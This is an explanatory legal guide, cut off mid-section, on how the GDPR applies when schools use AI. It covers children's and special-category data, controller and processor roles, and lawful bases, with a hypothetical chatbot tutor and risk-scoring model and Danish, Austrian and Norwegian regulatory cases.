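# Children's and special-category data under the GDPR: duties for AI in education

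## How the GDPR applies when a school uses AI

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally Regulation (EU) 2016/679, is the European Union's general law on personal data. The EU adopted it in April 2016, and it has applied since May 2018. It covers companies and public bodies, including state schools, and applies to computerised use of personal data whatever the software. It has no chapter on artificial intelligence or schools, so a school that uses an AI system follows the general rules, which are stricter for data that reveal a pupil's health, religion or another trait on a short protected list.

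The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) regulates AI systems and classes some of those used in education as high-risk. It applies alongside the GDPR and doesn't remove any of the GDPR's duties. The United Kingdom has had its own version of the GDPR since Brexit, so schools there have to start from the UK text.

### A school with two systems to buy

A hypothetical state secondary school in the EU, with 1,000 pupils aged 11 to 18, wants to use two AI systems. System A is a chatbot tutor that helps pupils with their schoolwork and logs their conversations and answers. System B is a model that uses marks, absences and support records (staff notes on pupils who get extra help) to score each pupil's risk of leaving school early.

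System A collects new data, and nobody can fully control what its logs contain, because a 13-year-old may type anything into the chat box. System B uses only records that the school already holds, but it produces a prediction about each pupil that no teacher had made before.

### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from Article 4 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016).

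Personal data are any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Examples include a pupil's maths mark and a line in the tutor's log under the username "pupil 0412", if the school can look up who that is. The term also covers opinions and assessments. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a trainee accountant who wanted to see his exam script, the Court of Justice (the EU's highest court) held that a candidate's written answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data. On that reading, a pupil's logged answers in system A and a risk score from system B are very likely personal data too.

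Processing is anything anyone does with personal data, including collecting, storing, consulting, combining and deleting it. Processing occurs when the tutor saves a conversation, and again when a teacher opens it a week later.

The controller is whoever decides why and how to use the data, and it has most of the duties. If a school decides to score its pupils on their risk of leaving school early, the school is the controller for that scoring. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf and on its instructions, as a company does when it hosts an AI tutor and stores the logs for the school. These roles depend on what each party actually does, so a company can be a controller even if its contract calls it a processor.

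Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as performance, health or behaviour. System B only does profiling, and System A may do it too, if it estimates a pupil's ability in order to pick the next exercise. The GDPR allows profiling in principle, but it most tightly restricts serious automated decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

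Article 9 lists the special categories of data. They cover a person's health, sex life, sexual orientation, race or ethnic origin, religion or philosophical beliefs, political views and membership of a trade union, as well as genetic data and any biometric data used to identify someone. A controller may use such data only under one of the exceptions in the same article. A note in a support record that a pupil has epilepsy is health data, and so is a pupil's unprompted message to an AI tutor about their own panic attacks. *NewsBox Datenschutz Ausgabe 11/2026* (2026), a German data protection newsletter from DataAgenda, states in a headline that Article 9 also applies to sensitive data that people enter into AI chatbots without being asked.

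The GDPR's list of special-category data is narrower than the everyday sense of "sensitive". It does not include marks, family income or detentions, even if a pupil would want them kept private. Data also does not become special-category just because it is about a child. A pupil's shoe size, for example, is children's data but not special-category data. A pupil's diagnosis is both, so the school has to meet the stricter expectations for each.

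### The principles in Article 5

Seven principles govern every use of personal data, and the more detailed duties mostly work them out:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: have a legal ground, treat people fairly and be open with them about what happens to their data.
- Purpose limitation: collect data for stated purposes and do not reuse them for incompatible ones.
- Data minimisation: use only the data that the purpose needs.
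- Accuracy: keep data correct, and fix or delete errors without delay.
- Storage limitation: keep data in identifiable form no longer than the purpose requires.
- Integrity and confidentiality: protect data against leaks, loss and unauthorised use.
- Accountability: the controller answers for all of the above and must be able to demonstrate it.

These rules are binding, and breaching them falls under the higher of Article 83's two bands of fines, up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is more. Schools may find accountability the hardest principle to meet with bought-in AI. A school that cannot explain which records feed system B, or how long the supplier of system A keeps its logs, will struggle to show that it complies, even if nothing has gone wrong.

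### Where children come in

The GDPR does not define "child". The Commission's first draft, in January 2012, defined a child as anyone under 18, but the final text dropped the definition. Article 8 sets an age threshold of 16, but only where an online service offered directly to a child relies on consent. A parent must give or authorise that consent if the child is under 16, or under a lower age set by national law, which cannot be less than 13. Bird & Bird's *Children* points out that the rule affects only certain online data and does not change national law on children's capacity to consent offline or on contracts with children. For the example school, the cautious course is to treat every pupil under 18 as a child. Its 18-year-olds have the ordinary protection given to adults.

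The GDPR's general statement on children is in a recital, one of the numbered explanatory paragraphs in its preamble. *Recital 38 Special Protection of Children's Personal Data*, as published on gdpr-info.eu, states that "Children merit specific protection with regard to their personal data" because they may be less aware of the risks, the safeguards and their own rights. It singles out marketing, the creation of personality or user profiles, and the collection of data through services offered directly to a child. System B arguably creates such a profile for all 1,000 pupils. The recital also makes an exception relevant to school counsellors, which is that preventive or counselling services offered directly to a child should not need a parent's consent.

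Several other GDPR provisions mention children. Article 6(1)(f) lets a controller rely on its legitimate interests unless they are outweighed by the interests of the person the data concern (the "data subject"), "in particular where the data subject is a child". Article 12 requires clear and plain language, especially in information addressed to a child, and under recital 58 the child should be able to understand it easily. Article 40 invites industry bodies to write codes of conduct on informing and protecting children and on obtaining parents' consent. Recital 75 lists the use of children's data as one of the factors that make processing risky.

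Recital 71 goes furthest, stating that decisions made solely by a machine and having legal or similarly significant effects "should not concern a child". Article 22, the operative rule on those decisions, has no such sentence. The Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that the preamble to an EU act, which contains the recitals, has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the act's provisions. Courts do use recitals to interpret unclear articles, so recital 71 is a strong warning to a school considering system B, but not a ban.

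The GDPR has no separate chapter on children, so for most duties a school applies the general rules, but to a higher standard because of its pupils' age. It needs to write plainer privacy notices, give more weight to pupils' interests when balancing them against others, and be more cautious about risk.

### Which texts bind, and who enforces them

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) is binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all member states. National parliaments don't have to pass it into law, and a parent can rely on it in a local court. When a national court is unsure what an article means, it can ask the Court of Justice, whose answer binds national courts across the EU. The GDPR leaves some matters to national law, including the age threshold in Article 8, much of the legal basis for processing data in public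 education, and whether authorities may fine public bodies. The rules for a school in Spain can therefore differ from those for a school in Ireland.

Each member state has at least one independent supervisory authority, such as Spain's AEPD, France's CNIL or Ireland's DPC. The authority handles complaints, investigates, and issues decisions that bind the school concerned unless a court overturns them. It can issue warnings, reprimands and orders, ban a particular use of data, and impose fines. In September 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, adopted draft guidelines on when to fine. Under the draft, a minor infringement generally leads to no fine, and an authority may issue a reprimand instead. Any other infringement carries a strong presumption in favour of a fine if the controller or processor acted intentionally or negligently.

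The EDPB also publishes guidelines that, according to the CNIL's *Guidelines and recommendations*, clarify the GDPR and illustrate it with concrete examples. They do not bind a school or a court, but a school that departs from them takes a risk, because the authority that would hear a complaint helped to write them. The EDPB's one binding power is to settle disputes between the authorities in cross-border cases. It used that power in cases about Instagram's and TikTok's handling of children's data, in 2022 and 2023 respectively.

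International statements carry even less legal weight. The Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide forum of data protection authorities, has adopted a resolution on AI in education that, according to the CNIL's *AI and Education*, encourages the sector to consider how sensitive school data are. Proposed EU laws are not binding until Parliament and the Council adopt them. This applies to the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR, and to the planned Kids Act. *EU-Datenschutzbehörde warnt vor Alterskontrollen* (Meineck, 2026) reports that the Kids Act would extend age checks to AI chatbots classed as risky.

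### The missing guidelines on children's data

General EDPB guidelines on children's data would be the most useful document for a school, but no draft or final version had been found by early December 2026. The EDPB announced on 28 January 2026 that it was working on them (*Data Protection Day 2026*, 2026). The work programme it adopted two weeks later lists them without the asterisk that marks texts already published in draft (EDPB, 2026). A news item that Europrivacy reposted in the spring or later described them as still in preparation. In June, the only guidance on the EDPB's topic page, *Children*, was a 2025 statement on checking users' ages.

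The EDPB's draft guidelines on children's data, once published, may still change, because the EDPB puts its drafts out for public comment and then revises them. *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), which explain when a controller may rely on legitimate interests, took twenty-five months to go from draft in October 2024 to final form on 10 November 2026. At that pace, a draft on children's data published this month would become final in early 2029.

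Those guidelines on legitimate interests have a section on children's data, but they are of limited use to the example school because public authorities cannot rely on that ground for their official tasks. The EDPB has also opened a website, *Privatsphäre für Kinder* ("Privacy for Kids" in English), to help children, parents and teachers learn about privacy, including privacy at school. It does not cover whether a head teacher should buy system B. For now, the school has to work out its answer from the Regulation, the rulings, EDPB guidelines on narrower subjects and whatever its national authority has published.

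### What each system triggers

The table follows the order in which the school would do the work. Several entries apply only under certain conditions, most of which the school can still change before it signs a contract, for example by switching off a feature or refusing a supplier's request to reuse the logs.

| Step | System A: chatbot tutor | System B: early-leaving score |
|---|---|---|
| Settle responsibility (Articles 4, 26, 28) | Contract with the supplier; check whether it uses the logs for its own ends | Establish whether the school or the education authority decides on the scoring |
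| Find a lawful basis (Articles 6, 8) | Yes; Article 8 matters only if the tutor relies on consent | Yes, including for reusing records that staff collected for other reasons |
| Identify special-category data (Article 9) | Yes, because of what pupils may type | Yes, because of the support records and what the model infers |
| Judge monitoring features | Only if the tutor also analyses faces, voices or moods | Only if camera or emotion data join the inputs |
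| Cut down and pseudonymise data (Articles 5, 25) | Short retention of logs; codes in place of names | Only the records that improve the prediction; codes in place of names |
| Decide on AI training (Articles 5, 6) | If the supplier wants to train on conversations | If past pupils' records train the model |
| Keep automated decisions lawful (Article 22) | If its marks count towards grades without a teacher's judgement | If staff simply act on the score |
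| Inform families and answer requests (Articles 12 to 21) | Yes, in words an 11-year-old can follow | Yes, including requests to see a score |
| Assess risks, then approve or refuse (Article 35) | Impact assessment likely | Impact assessment very likely |

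## Settling who is responsible: the school, the education authority or the supplier

The school first has to know who the controller is, and one product can have several. The supplier of system A, the chatbot tutor, is a processor when it stores a conversation so that the pupil can come back to it, but it becomes a controller if it studies the same conversation to improve its product. The school therefore has to assign roles for each purpose, because a single role for the supplier will usually be wrong.

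### Who decides the aim and the essential means

Under Article 4(7), a controller decides the "purposes and means" of the processing, or why and how it is done. The means are harder to pin down than the purposes, because a school that buys software rarely decides how it works. Under the EDPB's 2021 guidelines on controllers and processors, only the controller may decide the essential means, which include what data are processed, about whom, for how long, and who receives them. A processor may choose the software and the detailed security measures. A school that buys a standard product can still be the controller, provided it finds out how the product uses data and actively approves that use.

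Suppose the head teacher decides to run system B on all 1,000 pupils using their marks, absences and support records, and decides to keep each score for a year and show it only to form tutors. The school is the controller, even though the supplier designed the model. If the regional education authority instead orders every school to run the model, fixes the inputs and receives the scores, the authority is the controller for the scoring. The school probably remains a controller for what its own staff do with a score.

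National law can settle in advance who the controller is. In Spain, according to the AEPD's *Criterios para el tratamiento de datos personales en centros educativos*, the education authority is the controller for public schools, while private and state-subsidised schools are controllers themselves. In Denmark, the municipalities, which run the public schools, are the controllers.

Two bodies that decide together why and how personal data are processed are joint controllers. Article 26 requires them to agree openly who does what, especially who informs people and who answers their requests. Pupils can still exercise their rights against either body. It doesn't take much to become a joint controller. In *Fashion ID* (2019), which the Court of Justice decided under the GDPR's predecessor, an online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button sent visitors' data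 to Facebook. The Court held the shop jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards. A school that switches on a tool containing a tracker arguably risks being held jointly responsible too.

A supplier that decides alone to use pupils' data for its own purposes is a separate controller. The school then needs a legal ground for disclosing the data to that supplier.

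### What the contract with a processor must contain

Article 28 lets a controller use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, and it requires a binding written contract. The contract has to state the subject, duration, nature and purpose of the processing, the types of data and the groups of people concerned. It must also oblige the supplier to:

- use the data only on the school's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise;
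- bind its staff to confidentiality;
- keep the data secure;
- hire other processors only with the school's written authorisation, and on the same data protection terms;
- help the school answer requests from pupils and parents;
- help it with security, breach notifications and impact assessments;
- delete or return the data when the service ends, as the school chooses;
- supply the information needed to prove compliance, and allow audits.

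Spain's national, Catalan, Basque and Andalusian data protection authorities apply these terms strictly to school platforms in the AEPD's *Principios básicos para la contratación y uso de plataformas educativas digitales* (2026). Under these principles, a supplier may not reserve the power to change the purposes, categories of data or security conditions unilaterally. A generic certificate does not satisfy the audit right if it doesn't let the school check the actual processing. If a platform's terms change too often for the school to keep its records of lawfulness up to date, that may be reason enough to stop using the platform.

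The companies that a processor hires are sub-processors. For system A they might include a cloud host and the AI developer whose model writes the answers. Under the AEPD principles, the controller should know each sub-processor's identity, location and purpose, and have a real chance to object.

Some of these companies may be outside the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Transferring data to them requires a valid mechanism, usually a Commission decision that the country protects data adequately or the Commission's standard contractual clauses. If the school relies on the clauses, it must also check whether the destination's law undermines the protection they give. The school needs to check the current position on transfers to the United States before signing, because a mid-2026 headline on Computerworld's *Datatilsynet* page reports a warning from the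 Danish authority after a "bombshell" for EU–US transfers.

### Signs that a supplier is acting for itself

Under Article 28(10), a processor that breaks the rules by deciding for itself the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing, whatever its contract calls it. Signs of this can appear in both the terms and the product.

Product improvement is the most common aim of the supplier's own. A clause allowing the supplier to use data "to improve our services" describes such an aim, particularly if it covers products the school hasn't bought. Fixing a fault the school has reported is different, because the school wants it done.

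Analytics can be harder to spot, because suppliers often put usage data in a separate category with its own privacy policy. The AEPD principles distinguish what users write or upload from what the platform generates automatically, such as IP addresses, device identifiers, location and activity logs. They warn that the controller may lack detailed knowledge and control of the automatically generated data.

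Advertising and tracking are the clearest signs that a supplier is acting as a controller in its own right, because a school doesn't need advertising cookies to teach. Terms that the pupil has to accept personally are another warning sign, since they suggest that the supplier is dealing with the child directly, outside the school's contract.

Extra services bundled into a platform also need a separate check. The Spanish authorities list AI tools among the optional services that may have their own terms and fall outside the processor contract. If system A is added as a new feature to a platform the school already uses, the existing contract may not cover it.

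### Denmark: Google Workspace and Chromebooks

The longest-running dispute over these roles began in Helsingør, a Danish municipality that gave its pupils Chromebooks (laptops that run Google's ChromeOS) and Google Workspace for Education. According to The Local (2024), a father complained in 2019 that his eight-year-old son's name and school were visible on YouTube. A friend had posted a message from the boy's school computer. ComplyCloud's *The Chromebook Case 1* explains that the municipality had given Google pupils' full names, schools and year groups to create the accounts, including those of pupils whose names and addresses were officially protected.

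Helsingør reported the matter to the Danish supervisory authority in 2020, according to the local-government news service DKNYT. In 2021 the authority issued serious criticism, a form of reprimand, and ordered Helsingør to carry out a risk assessment. On 14 July 2022 it banned Helsingør from processing personal data with Chromebooks and Workspace, and on 18 August it upheld the ban. According to ComplyCloud's *The Chromebook Case 3*, Helsingør had assessed Workspace but not the Chrome browser or the operating system underneath it.

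The ban on Helsingør didn't last. Datatilsynet (2024), as the Danish authority is called, relates in its later decision that it suspended the ban on 8 September 2022 and issued four orders instead. By 24 October it had sent the same orders to 52 other municipalities. They had to:

- amend the contract so that it showed where the "processor" was really a controller, and for which purposes;
- map the data flows through every layer of the technology;
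- update the impact assessment;
- submit a dated plan for whatever they could not put right by 3 November 2022.

KL, the association of Danish municipalities, answered for all 53. Its final reply, with 32 annexes, arrived on 30 June 2023.

That reply showed that Google had different roles for different software on the same school laptop. In Workspace, Google was a processor for content such as pupils' documents, but a controller for "service data", which were mainly diagnostic data about how pupils used the product. In ChromeOS and the Chrome browser, it was the controller for everything. The municipalities had no contract with Google for those two products. Google's general terms of service applied instead, and for ChromeOS these were an agreement between Google and the individual pupil, with the parents.

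On 30 January 2024 the authority ruled on the purposes for which the municipalities could pass personal data to Google, where Google would act as a controller. It accepted disclosures for delivering the services, making them more secure and reliable, communicating with the municipalities and meeting legal obligations. It found no sufficient legal basis for disclosures to maintain and improve Workspace, ChromeOS and Chrome, to measure the performance of ChromeOS and Chrome, or to develop new features for them.

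KL had proposed a two-step test, in which the municipalities would first justify handing over data to obtain the service, and Google's further uses would then count as Google's own reuse. The authority rejected this because Google's other purposes were already in the terms when the municipalities handed over the data, so the municipalities needed a legal basis for all of them. The authority distinguished this from cases where a recipient later decides on a new use independently.

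KL also argued that teaching tools go out of date unless suppliers learn from how people use them, and that schools are expected under Danish school law to integrate IT fully. Google said its engineers had no interest in individual pupils and worked with large datasets under pseudonymous identifiers. The authority accepted that tools need development, that this kind of processing was less intrusive and that Google did not use the data for marketing. It did not consider this enough, because pupils had to use the tools, the improvements also benefited products that Google sells on the open market, and nothing in the school law or its preparatory documents showed that parliament had intended such disclosures.

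The authority ordered the municipalities to say by 1 March 2024 how they would comply, and to comply by 1 August. It said they could stop the data flows, get Google to stop processing the data for the disputed purposes, or get parliament to pass a clear enough law. Ignoring the order would have been a criminal offence, punishable by a fine or up to six months in prison.

The municipalities took the second route. KL and Google agreed in June that Google would not use the data for those purposes. According to an official answer published by Folketinget, the Danish parliament, the authority told KL on 10 July 2024 that the agreement satisfied the order. DKNYT reported that some questions remained open, including the clarity of the contracts, transfers to countries with inadequate protection, and how much a controller must document about sub-processors. The authority put the last question to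 the EDPB, which answered in October 2024 that controllers should have the identity of every sub-processor readily available, however far down the chain.

In January 2026, the authority issued serious criticism of 51 of the municipalities for their original mistake. According to the summary of the decision in Lov&Data's *Nytt om personvern* (2026), a controller cannot lawfully buy a product and start using it without first establishing what processing takes place, and negotiating a good contract later does not correct that failure.

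### Austria: Microsoft 365 Education

The Danish authority directed its orders at the municipalities. In Austria the authority ruled against the supplier.

In June 2024 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed two complaints about Microsoft 365 Education with Austria's data protection authority, the DSB. The first began when a father asked to see the data held on his child. Microsoft referred him to the school, which could give only minimal information because it had no access to the data Microsoft held. noyb complained against everyone who might be responsible: the school, the local education board, the ministry of education and Microsoft in the United States.

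The DSB decided that complaint on 8 October 2025. It found that Microsoft had violated the right of access, which lets people obtain their own data. The Record's *Microsoft violated EU law in handling of kids’ data* reports that the DSB also found that cookies had been used without consent. Techzine's *Microsoft 365 Education violates GDPR* reports that the DSB ordered the deletion of relevant data. According to noyb, as summarised in MLex's *Microsoft handed Austrian GDPR decision on student tracking, Noyb says* (2025), the DSB held that Microsoft had wrongly shifted its duties onto schools and public bodies that lacked control over the data.

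How the DSB divided responsibility is less clear. The security news site CyberInsider reported that the DSB held Microsoft, the ministry and the school jointly responsible. If so, the school's ignorance did not free it from responsibility. Public accounts of the case come largely from noyb, which has an interest in stressing Microsoft's part. In October the DSB confirmed only that it had issued a decision, according to Gulf News' *Austria finds Microsoft ‘illegally’ tracked students*.

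The second decision, dated 21 January 2026, concerned cookies on a pupil's devices. According to Microsoft's documentation, as reported by noyb (2026), these cookies analyse behaviour, collect browser data and serve advertising. The DSB found that Microsoft had no legal basis for using them, and gave it four weeks to stop using technically unnecessary cookies on the complainant's devices. Both the school and the ministry said they had not known about the cookies before the complaints.

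Microsoft argued that its Irish subsidiary was in charge of the product in Europe, but the DSB held that the American parent took the relevant decisions. This mattered because the Irish authority would probably have led the case if the controller had been based in Ireland.

A Microsoft spokesperson told AFP that the company was reviewing the January decision and maintained that the product meets data protection requirements. TelecomLead's *Austria Rules Microsoft 365 Education Tracked Students, Exposing GDPR Failures in Schools* noted that Microsoft could appeal to Austria's Federal Administrative Court. It is unconfirmed whether Microsoft did, so a school shouldn't treat the January ruling as final.

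### Why schools struggle to act as controllers

The controller is supposed to instruct the processor, but in practice a school buys a standard product on standard terms. The supplier may serve millions of pupils and has little reason to rewrite its contract for a school with a thousand. The Austrian school could not answer a parent's request because Microsoft held the data. Even when the Danish municipalities acted together, Google did not change its practice until mid-2024, almost two years after the ban.

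Larger institutions, which are much better placed than a head teacher with a part-time IT technician, have had trouble too. In May 2021 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) began investigating the European Commission's use of Microsoft 365 under the separate data protection regulation for EU institutions. It found infringements in March 2024, and the Commission needed until July 2025 to bring its use into compliance.

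Regulators have not accepted this as an excuse. In its 2024 decision, Datatilsynet wrote that neither a supplier's market position nor a product's standard design can justify breaking the rules. In Iceland, where the GDPR also applies, the data protection authority fined the municipality of Hafnarfjörður €18,580 as the controller for its use of Google Workspace for Education, according to the EDPB's *Icelandic SA* (2024). The fine seems hard on a municipality that couldn't have rewritten Google's terms, but it chose the product, and a controller that can't change the terms can still refuse to buy.

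Sharing the work is the most realistic remedy. The Danish authority encourages controllers that use the same system to assess its risks together, though each controller remains responsible, especially if its set-up differs from the common one. In Spain, INTEF, the education ministry's technology institute, had evaluated 1,144 digital resources by July 2026, according to its *Actualización de las «Orientaciones sobre el uso de herramientas digitales»* (2026). The example school should ask its education authority for a list of evaluated resources before reading system A's terms.

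### The teacher with a personal AI account

A school's contracts with its suppliers do not protect pupils' data that a teacher enters into another service. Suppose a teacher pastes pupils' essays into a free chatbot and asks for marking comments. The teacher has accepted the provider's consumer terms, but the school has no Article 28 contract with the provider, so the school cannot give instructions, carry out an audit or insist on deletion. The provider may keep the essays or train on them for its own purposes, which would make it a controller, and the school may never find out.

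Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, addressed this in its *Guía de protección de datos en el ámbito educativo* (guide to data protection in education), published on 30 November 2026. The AEPD (2026) describes it as a practical document with more than 110 questions and answers for schools, teachers, pupils, families and education authorities. It covers digital platforms, biometric data and recordings, and has a separate section on AI. For schools outside Spain, the guide only indicates how their own authority might read the same rules.

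The guide, as quoted in Chiappe's (2026) *Spanish data protection agency bans teachers from checking pupils' mobile phones*, bars teachers from entering pupils' names, email addresses, gender, dates of birth or results into freely available AI tools on their own initiative, unless they have the controller's authorisation or an appropriate legal basis. This restriction "also applies when teachers use their personal AI accounts". Teachers also must not upload their assessments of pupils, but they may use AI to create general teaching materials that contain no pupil data.

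Under the AEPD's older criteria for schools, teachers are to use only the applications that the controller has provided. This leaves them little room to decide for themselves, even though the phrase "or an appropriate legal basis" might seem to allow it.

The school most likely remains responsible for the pasted essays. CATEDU, a Spanish teacher-training body, warns that teachers who use unapproved tools could become responsible for the data themselves. That warning fits a teacher who uses pupils' data for private ends, such as writing a book, but marking essays is the school's work, and the school has a duty to train its staff and give them clear rules.

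The incident may also be a personal data breach. If so, the school generally has 72 hours after becoming aware of it to notify its supervisory authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put pupils at risk. Such cases appear to be common. On 1 December 2026, the Danish authority, Datatilsynet, said in *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026) that it would focus more on the unintended use of personal data in public AI tools after receiving many breach reports.

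The AEPD's *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, a leaflet for the general public, recommends removing names and other unneeded details before giving a document to an AI assistant. This helps, but a pupil's essay about their own family may identify the pupil even without a name. The school would do better to offer an approved tool than to rely on a ban alone, because a ban does not reduce teachers' marking.

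### Roles for the two systems

The table assumes that national law leaves these decisions to the example school. Where the law makes the education authority the controller, as in Spanish public schools, the authority takes the school's place.

| System and purpose | Who decides | Roles | What the school should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: tutor pupils and store their conversations | School | School controller; supplier processor | Sign an Article 28 contract and approve the sub-processors |
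| A: keep the service secure and fix faults | School, or supplier if it sets its own aims for usage data | Supplier processor, or separate controller for those data | List the usage data and limit them to what the service needs |
| A: improve the supplier's other products | Supplier | Supplier separate controller | Refuse, unless there is a legal ground for the disclosure |
| A: train the supplier's AI on conversations for its own use | Supplier | Supplier separate controller | Keep it switched off unless the reuse passes its own legal test |
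| A: advertising or tracking cookies | Supplier | Supplier controller; school possibly joint controller for the collection | Refuse, and test the product for cookies before pupils use it |
| B: score pupils at the school's own choice | School | School controller; supplier processor | Sign an Article 28 contract and fix the inputs, retention period and access |
| B: score pupils on the education authority's orders | Authority | Authority controller for the scoring; school controller for its own use of the scores | Get the division of duties in writing |
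| B: score pupils under a scheme that school and authority design together | Both | Joint controllers; supplier processor | Make an Article 26 arrangement and tell families its main points |
| B: compare schools for the supplier's own market research | Supplier | Supplier separate controller | Refuse the use of pupils' data |

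## Choosing a lawful basis for using pupils' data

Once the example school knows which uses of pupils' data it controls, it needs a lawful basis for each of them. Article 6 of the GDPR offers six:

- consent: the person has agreed to the use;
- contract: the use is necessary for a contract with that person;
- legal obligation: the use is necessary for something the law requires of the controller;
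- vital interests: the use is necessary to protect someone's life;
- public task: the use is necessary for a task in the public interest or for exercising official authority;
- legitimate interests: the use is necessary for an interest of the controller or a third party, and the person's own interests do not outweigh it.

The Court of Justice called this list "exhaustive and restrictive" in *Hauptpersonalrat der Lehrerinnen und Lehrer beim Hessischen Kultusministerium* (C-34/21, 2023). A school therefore can't justify a system just by pointing out that it helps pupils learn.

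Article 6(1) of the GDPR lists consent first, but the order has no legal significance. A state school should first consider legal obligation and public task, and rely on consent only for things pupils can really refuse.

### Legal obligation

Legal obligation suits duties that leave the school little choice, such as a legal requirement to report absences to the municipality, but it rarely suits AI. In 2023 an expert group appointed by the government of Norway, where the GDPR also applies, considered whether this basis could cover learning analytics, the analysis of data about pupils' work to improve teaching and learning. The group found that schools' duties, such as adapting lessons to each pupil, mostly leave the method to the teacher, and that schools can fulfil them without learning analytics.

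The choice of lawful basis also affects pupils' rights. Under Article 21, pupils can object to uses of their data that rely on public task, but not to those that rely on a legal obligation. The group saw this as a reason for caution.

### Public task and the necessity test

Public task is the appropriate lawful basis for most uses of pupils' data in state-school teaching. National law requires the school to teach, so there is rarely any doubt that it has a public task. The school still has to show that each use of the data is necessary for that task.

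To count as "necessary", a use of personal data must be more than useful, but it doesn't have to be indispensable. Recital 39 allows the use only if the purpose could not reasonably be achieved by other means. In *Huber* (2008), decided under the GDPR's predecessor, the Court of Justice accepted that a central German register of foreign nationals could be necessary if it helped the authorities apply residence law more effectively and held only the data they needed to do so. By analogy, a school can argue that a tool achieves its purpose clearly better than less intrusive means, but it needs evidence.

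The Norwegian group had the same difficulty. It found that schools can do without learning analytics, which on a strict reading would mean that learning analytics is not necessary. The group nevertheless thought it could be necessary where it has enough teaching value, for example by giving teachers a better basis for adapting lessons, and does limited harm to privacy. That seems a fair reading of *Huber*, but it makes the legality of a tool depend on proof that it works, and such proof is scarce. *Activity data for Assessment and Adaptation*, from SLATE, the University of Bergen's learning research centre, calls for further research on what value learning analytics adds for the people involved.

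The school should ask whether system A, the chatbot tutor, could work with shorter logs or without pupils' names. For system B, the early-leaving score, it should compare the model with a form tutor who has a list of absences. If the form tutor picks out nearly the same pupils, the school will struggle to show that the model needs pupils' support records.

### How clear the national law has to be

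Under Article 6(3), EU or national law must provide the basis for a public task. That law must pursue an aim in the public interest and be proportionate to it. It may also specify the types of data, the recipients and the storage periods.

The recitals differ on how detailed the law has to be. Recital 45 says the GDPR does not require a specific law for each use of data, which supports relying on a general education act. Recital 41 says the law should be clear and precise, and that people should be able to foresee how it applies to them. A pupil could hardly foresee the use of system B from a law requiring the school to "adapt teaching to each pupil".

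Case C-34/21 arose from lessons that schools in the German state of Hesse streamed live during the Covid-19 pandemic. According to HBDI (2023), the state's data protection authority, pupils could join by video only if they or their parents consented, but the rules did not provide for teachers' consent. The teachers' staff committee sued. The education minister relied on a state law that let employers use staff data where necessary for the employment relationship.

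The Court of Justice found that this law seemed only to repeat the GDPR's own necessity condition, so it did not appear to be one of the "more specific rules" on employees' data that Article 88 allows. A national court would normally have to disregard such a law, but the Court told the German court to check first whether it could still serve as a legal basis under Article 6(3). The Court also said that the legal obligation or public task basis might cover the streaming.

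The ruling concerns teachers' data, so a school can't cite it as approval for asking pupils to consent. The Court did not examine the pupils' consent, which is open to doubt if the only alternative was to miss the lesson. The ruling confirms that a public task must have a basis in law, but the Court did not say how precise an education act has to be before a school can use AI under it.

Norway has examined that question more closely. Its data protection authority, called Datatilsynet like its Danish counterpart, runs a "sandbox" where it works through legal problems with organisations developing AI. The AVT project (Activity Data for Assessment and Adaptation) joined in 2021 (SLATE, 2021). SLATE, Oslo's education agency and the association of local authorities ran the project together. Datatilsynet's *Reports from the sandbox projects* dates the project's report to March 2022 and gives the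 central question as how schools could use learning analytics for individual assessment and adapted teaching while protecting pupils' privacy. Cyndecka, a data protection lawyer who worked on the project, looked for a basis in the GDPR and for the required supplementary basis in the Norwegian Education Act.

The sandbox report listed several privacy risks. Pupils may hold back if they know a system is recording and analysing what they write, and the technology may cause them stress. The data may be inaccurate, reveal special-category information or concern third parties. A tool meant to support a teacher's decision may end up making it. These risks help explain why the authority wanted more than a general power in the Education Act. In a 2021 consultation, it said that the legal basis "should set out fixed, objective, statutory criteria for the processing".

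The expert group, which built on this work, examined three duties in Norwegian school law: adapting teaching, giving feedback during a course and improving the quality of schools. It considered all three relevant to learning analytics, but none clear enough. For example, pupils cannot predict from the duty to adapt teaching which data a school will use or how, and the duty contains no safeguards on purpose, quantity or accuracy. Parliament had not considered the consequences for data protection when it created that duty. A general clause from 2021, which lets schools process personal data when necessary for their statutory tasks, did not solve the problem because it creates no independent legal basis.

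The Norwegian government's expert group therefore proposed a new paragraph that would let schools use "machine analysis and alignment" of pupils' data where this is ethically and pedagogically sound and necessary for their statutory tasks. Schools could identify pupils only as far as the purpose requires. The group acknowledged that the paragraph would clarify the existing bases without creating a new one, and it worried that a clearer rule might encourage schools to analyse more. The wording is also still broad, since it doesn't specify types of data or storage periods.

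Lawmakers can be more precise about narrower uses. The 2023 bill for a new Norwegian Education Act had separate legal bases for handling data when a pupil changes school and for preventing absence from education. In March 2026 the education ministry (Kunnskapsdepartementet) proposed letting schools share more data about a pupil who changes school, without asking the pupil or the parents for consent (*Endringer i opplæringslova og barnehageloven mv. (samleproposisjon)*, 2026).

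The Norwegian views don't bind schools elsewhere, and Datatilsynet describes its sandbox conclusions as guidance, not binding decisions. The reasoning is still useful in other countries because they all apply the same Article 6(3). The law needs to be more specific when a system reveals more about pupils and when they are less able to foresee this. A general education act is probably enough for a tool that stores a pupil's exercises and shows them to the teacher, because families would expect that, but probably not for a model that combines years of records into a prediction about each child.

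A school that records "public interest" as its lawful basis should also name the section of national law it relies on.

### Contract and vital interests

A controller can rely on the contract basis only if the person whose data it uses is a party to the contract. The school's contract with the supplier of system A doesn't qualify, because the pupils aren't parties to it. If the supplier asks each pupil to accept its terms, whether a child can make such a contract depends on national law. *Mind the Gap*, a paper on age checks by the European think tank interface, finds that online services rely on contracts with minors without checking whether the minors have the legal capacity to make them.

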